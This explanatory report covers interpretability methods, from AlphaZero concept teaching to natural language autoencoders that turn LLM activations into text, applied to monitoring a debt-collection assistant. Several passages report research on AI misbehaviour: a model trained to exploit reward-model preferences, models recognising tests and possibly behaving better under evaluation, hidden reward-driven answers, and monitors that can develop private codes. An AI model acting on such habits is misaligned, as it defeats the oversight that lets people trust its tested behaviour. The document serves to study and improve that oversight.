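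The first filter trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and kept only the concepts it could learn and apply to new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with human games and removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games described them just as well. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

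Four grandmasters took part, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Schut and colleagues report.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
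|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

Schut (2025) reports in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* that the grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because a net gain of 11 puzzles spread over the concepts in this way gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but it is more likely to be due to chance than the reported error suggests.

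Schut also notes that the study had no puzzles on a concept the grandmasters hadn't studied, so the grandmasters may have learned to look for the kind of move a chess engine tends to play, rather than any particular concept. Schut adds that players at this level already work with engines all the time, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

We can't conclude much from these results about non-experts. Schut and colleagues chose top players because machine concepts might be just within their reach, and relied on their ability to generalize from a few positions. Someone who reviews debt collection messages may lack that ability. Reviewers with years of experience in fraud might do better, since experts find narrow categories in their own field easy to use. But even the grandmasters missed more than half of the final puzzles. AlphaZero's wins are also a strong reason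 to trust its chess concepts, and a reviewer has no such reason to trust a machine's concept of a bad message.

However, a company could use the same design by giving reviewers unlabelled examples of a detector's category, explaining the answers, and then testing them on new examples and on a category they hadn't studied. This doesn't require a new word, since the grandmasters never saw a name for any of the concepts.

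### Two objections to new words

Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close on its own as models grow. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that models still react to tiny input changes that mean nothing to people, and that the gap will widen as systems better than us do things we don't know how to do. The evidence for their view is mixed. Image classifiers trained on several resolutions at once made mistakes that people could understand, so better design may reduce these reactions. A system can also surpass people by calculating further with familiar concepts, a possibility that Schut and colleagues acknowledge. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give good reason not to count on convergence, but they don't establish that divergence is likely.

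Others object that new words are unnecessary because a long description can express what a single existing word doesn't. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that this may be possible but consider it impractical. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to describe a house each time and couldn't form "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that existing words can't express the same concepts. In the follow-up study, long descriptions worked at least as well as the new word for four of the seven concepts.

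People had picked those seven concepts and could already name them, which favours the objection. The same study trained a word for responses that a stronger model would consider more probable, a quality that people can't easily see. The new word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the request contained five examples instead. For short responses, the new word did worse than examples, at 74% against 92%. New words may therefore be most useful for qualities that people find hard to describe, which a reviewer would also struggle to understand.

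### From activations to sentences and back

Free text puts the second objection to a harder test, because it uses ordinary English for whatever a model's activations contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method for this at Anthropic in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models that translate activations into text and back:

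1. Take the activations h for one token from a chosen layer of the model under study, often about two thirds of the way through.
2. Give h to the verbalizer, a copy of the model. It receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, a second copy that ends at the chosen layer. It produces an estimate ĥ of the original activations.
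4. Measure the reconstruction loss, which is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the estimate.

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small loss and adjusts the reconstructor to make better estimates from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of h from the mean activations)

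Suppose guessing the mean every time gives an average squared distance of 0.50, and reconstructing from the descriptions gives 0.15. The fraction explained is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70, but this doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true.

The verbalizer initially wrote nonsense because it had never received activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each token. This brought the fraction explained to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

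The loss doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the two models could develop a private code. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the fraction explained kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a code by paraphrasing the final descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The fraction explained fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

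### Finding what nobody thought to list

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the request into English but left the answer in the original language. A list of concepts chosen in advance for monitoring would be unlikely to include "treats the user as a Russian speaker."

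They also tested the method in an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, because it had read that the models used to score AI responses prefer them. An AI auditor won if it discovered this common cause. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and without access to the training data, compared with under 3% with other tools. The descriptions helped considerably, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

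The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer included some of the individual habits but not their common cause. When the auditor could search the training documents about the scoring models, searching worked well by itself and the descriptions added nothing.

### Signs that a model has recognized a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters because a model may behave better in a test than in normal use. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but others may suspect one without writing it down.

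To look for unspoken awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model check the description for each token. They flagged a transcript if even one description referred to a test. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where Claude never said it suspected a test, and in 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

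Nobody can check these figures against what the model represents, so the researchers changed the conditions and tested whether the rates moved as expected. The rates rose when the model was steered towards awareness and fell when it was steered away. They were the same or lower with more realistic test prompts, though some of those differences could be due to chance.

The measure is still too crude to estimate how often the model recognizes a test. It flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's written suspicion didn't mention that suspicion.

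The flags also depended on a fixed category. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness, because GPQA is a well-known test for AI, while "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers agreed with the automatic checker on 97% of 186 descriptions, but they first had to decide what counted as "aware of a test". With free text, people still have to decide borderline cases when they want to count something.

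### Changing the description to change the behaviour

If a description captures something the model uses, editing it should change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This worked about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

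A second experiment gives better evidence that the text reflects more than the next word. A hidden instruction rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't specify a number. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

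### False details

The descriptions often make false claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate substantial but give no overall percentage, and it stayed about the same throughout training. The errors usually concern specifics. One description of a passage on Korean historical records got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens, since true claims recurred more often than false ones.

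They could check only claims about the text. A reviewer can look up whether a customer mentioned the tax office, but not whether the assistant was "planning to frighten the customer". People use the method to get claims of the second kind, and the error rate for those is unknown.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce the errors in November by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, "Korean language club" became "language or cultural participation", which is harder to get wrong. Doing it only in a short final phase improved accuracy and added little vagueness. But the model that judged the claims neither rewarded nor penalized claims about inner states, because it couldn't check them. The training may therefore make the descriptions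 look more trustworthy without improving the claims about inner states, which matter most.

In their other tests, the small model Qwen3-8B was better at guessing an author's age group or native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the author's text. The descriptions therefore drew out information the model had but didn't report when asked. Neither longer training nor the improved method helped much on a harder test, which was to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a description could show that the assistant registered the customer's debt, but not whether the debt caused the threat.

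### Asking questions instead

A company with a particular concern can use an activation oracle, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). This saves the reader from searching through paragraphs, but the question can suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues slightly reworded their questions, scores rose or fell by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An unprompted mention of a threat in a description is better evidence than a "yes" to "Is the assistant threatening the customer?"

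Another compromise is to keep a fixed list but allow longer entries. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores how well each candidate phrase fits a model's activations. The company could then check for phrases such as "report to the authorities", but it would again find only phrases that someone had put on the list.

### Fixed lists, new words and free text compared

| | Fixed list of existing words | New words | Free text |
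|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The company can measure it for each label before use | Also measurable, but annotators must first learn the word | Measurable only after someone sorts the text into categories |
| Coverage | Whatever someone thought to include | One more concept for each set of examples | Potentially anything in the activations, but with unpredictable gaps |
| Auditability | Each label can have a known error rate | Tests can show the word's effects, but its meaning lies in examples and numbers | Anyone can read it, but claims about inner states have no known error rate |
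| Reader's effort | Low | Moderate, because reviewers must remember each word | High |

A description can run to about 500 tokens, so 50 descriptions of one conversation can come to 25,000 tokens, or almost 19,000 words. For 10,000 conversations a day, the verbalizer would have to write 250 million tokens, and another model would have to read them. GAVEL's detector, by contrast, adds hardly any computing time. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this work by describing the average activations of a whole passage. This worked well for invented facts, which affect every token of the passage, but it weakened the signal of a secret word that showed up mainly at one token.

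Free text is also harder to audit than its readability suggests. The verbalizer picks its words partly at random, so its description of the same activations can change between runs, unlike a fixed label with a stored score. A customer who disputed an alert might get a different explanation each time they asked.

The debt collector could instead use free text to find candidates for its fixed list. It would describe the activations from a few dozen conversations that led to complaints and look for themes that recur across tokens and conversations. Suppose several descriptions mention that the customer is unlikely to check a claim. The company could turn this into the label "makes a claim about the law that the customer has no way to check", test it with annotators and train a probe for it that takes little compute to run. If annotators apply the definition consistently but reviewers still infer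 more from the name than the definition covers, a new word such as "paypush" would be worth teaching.
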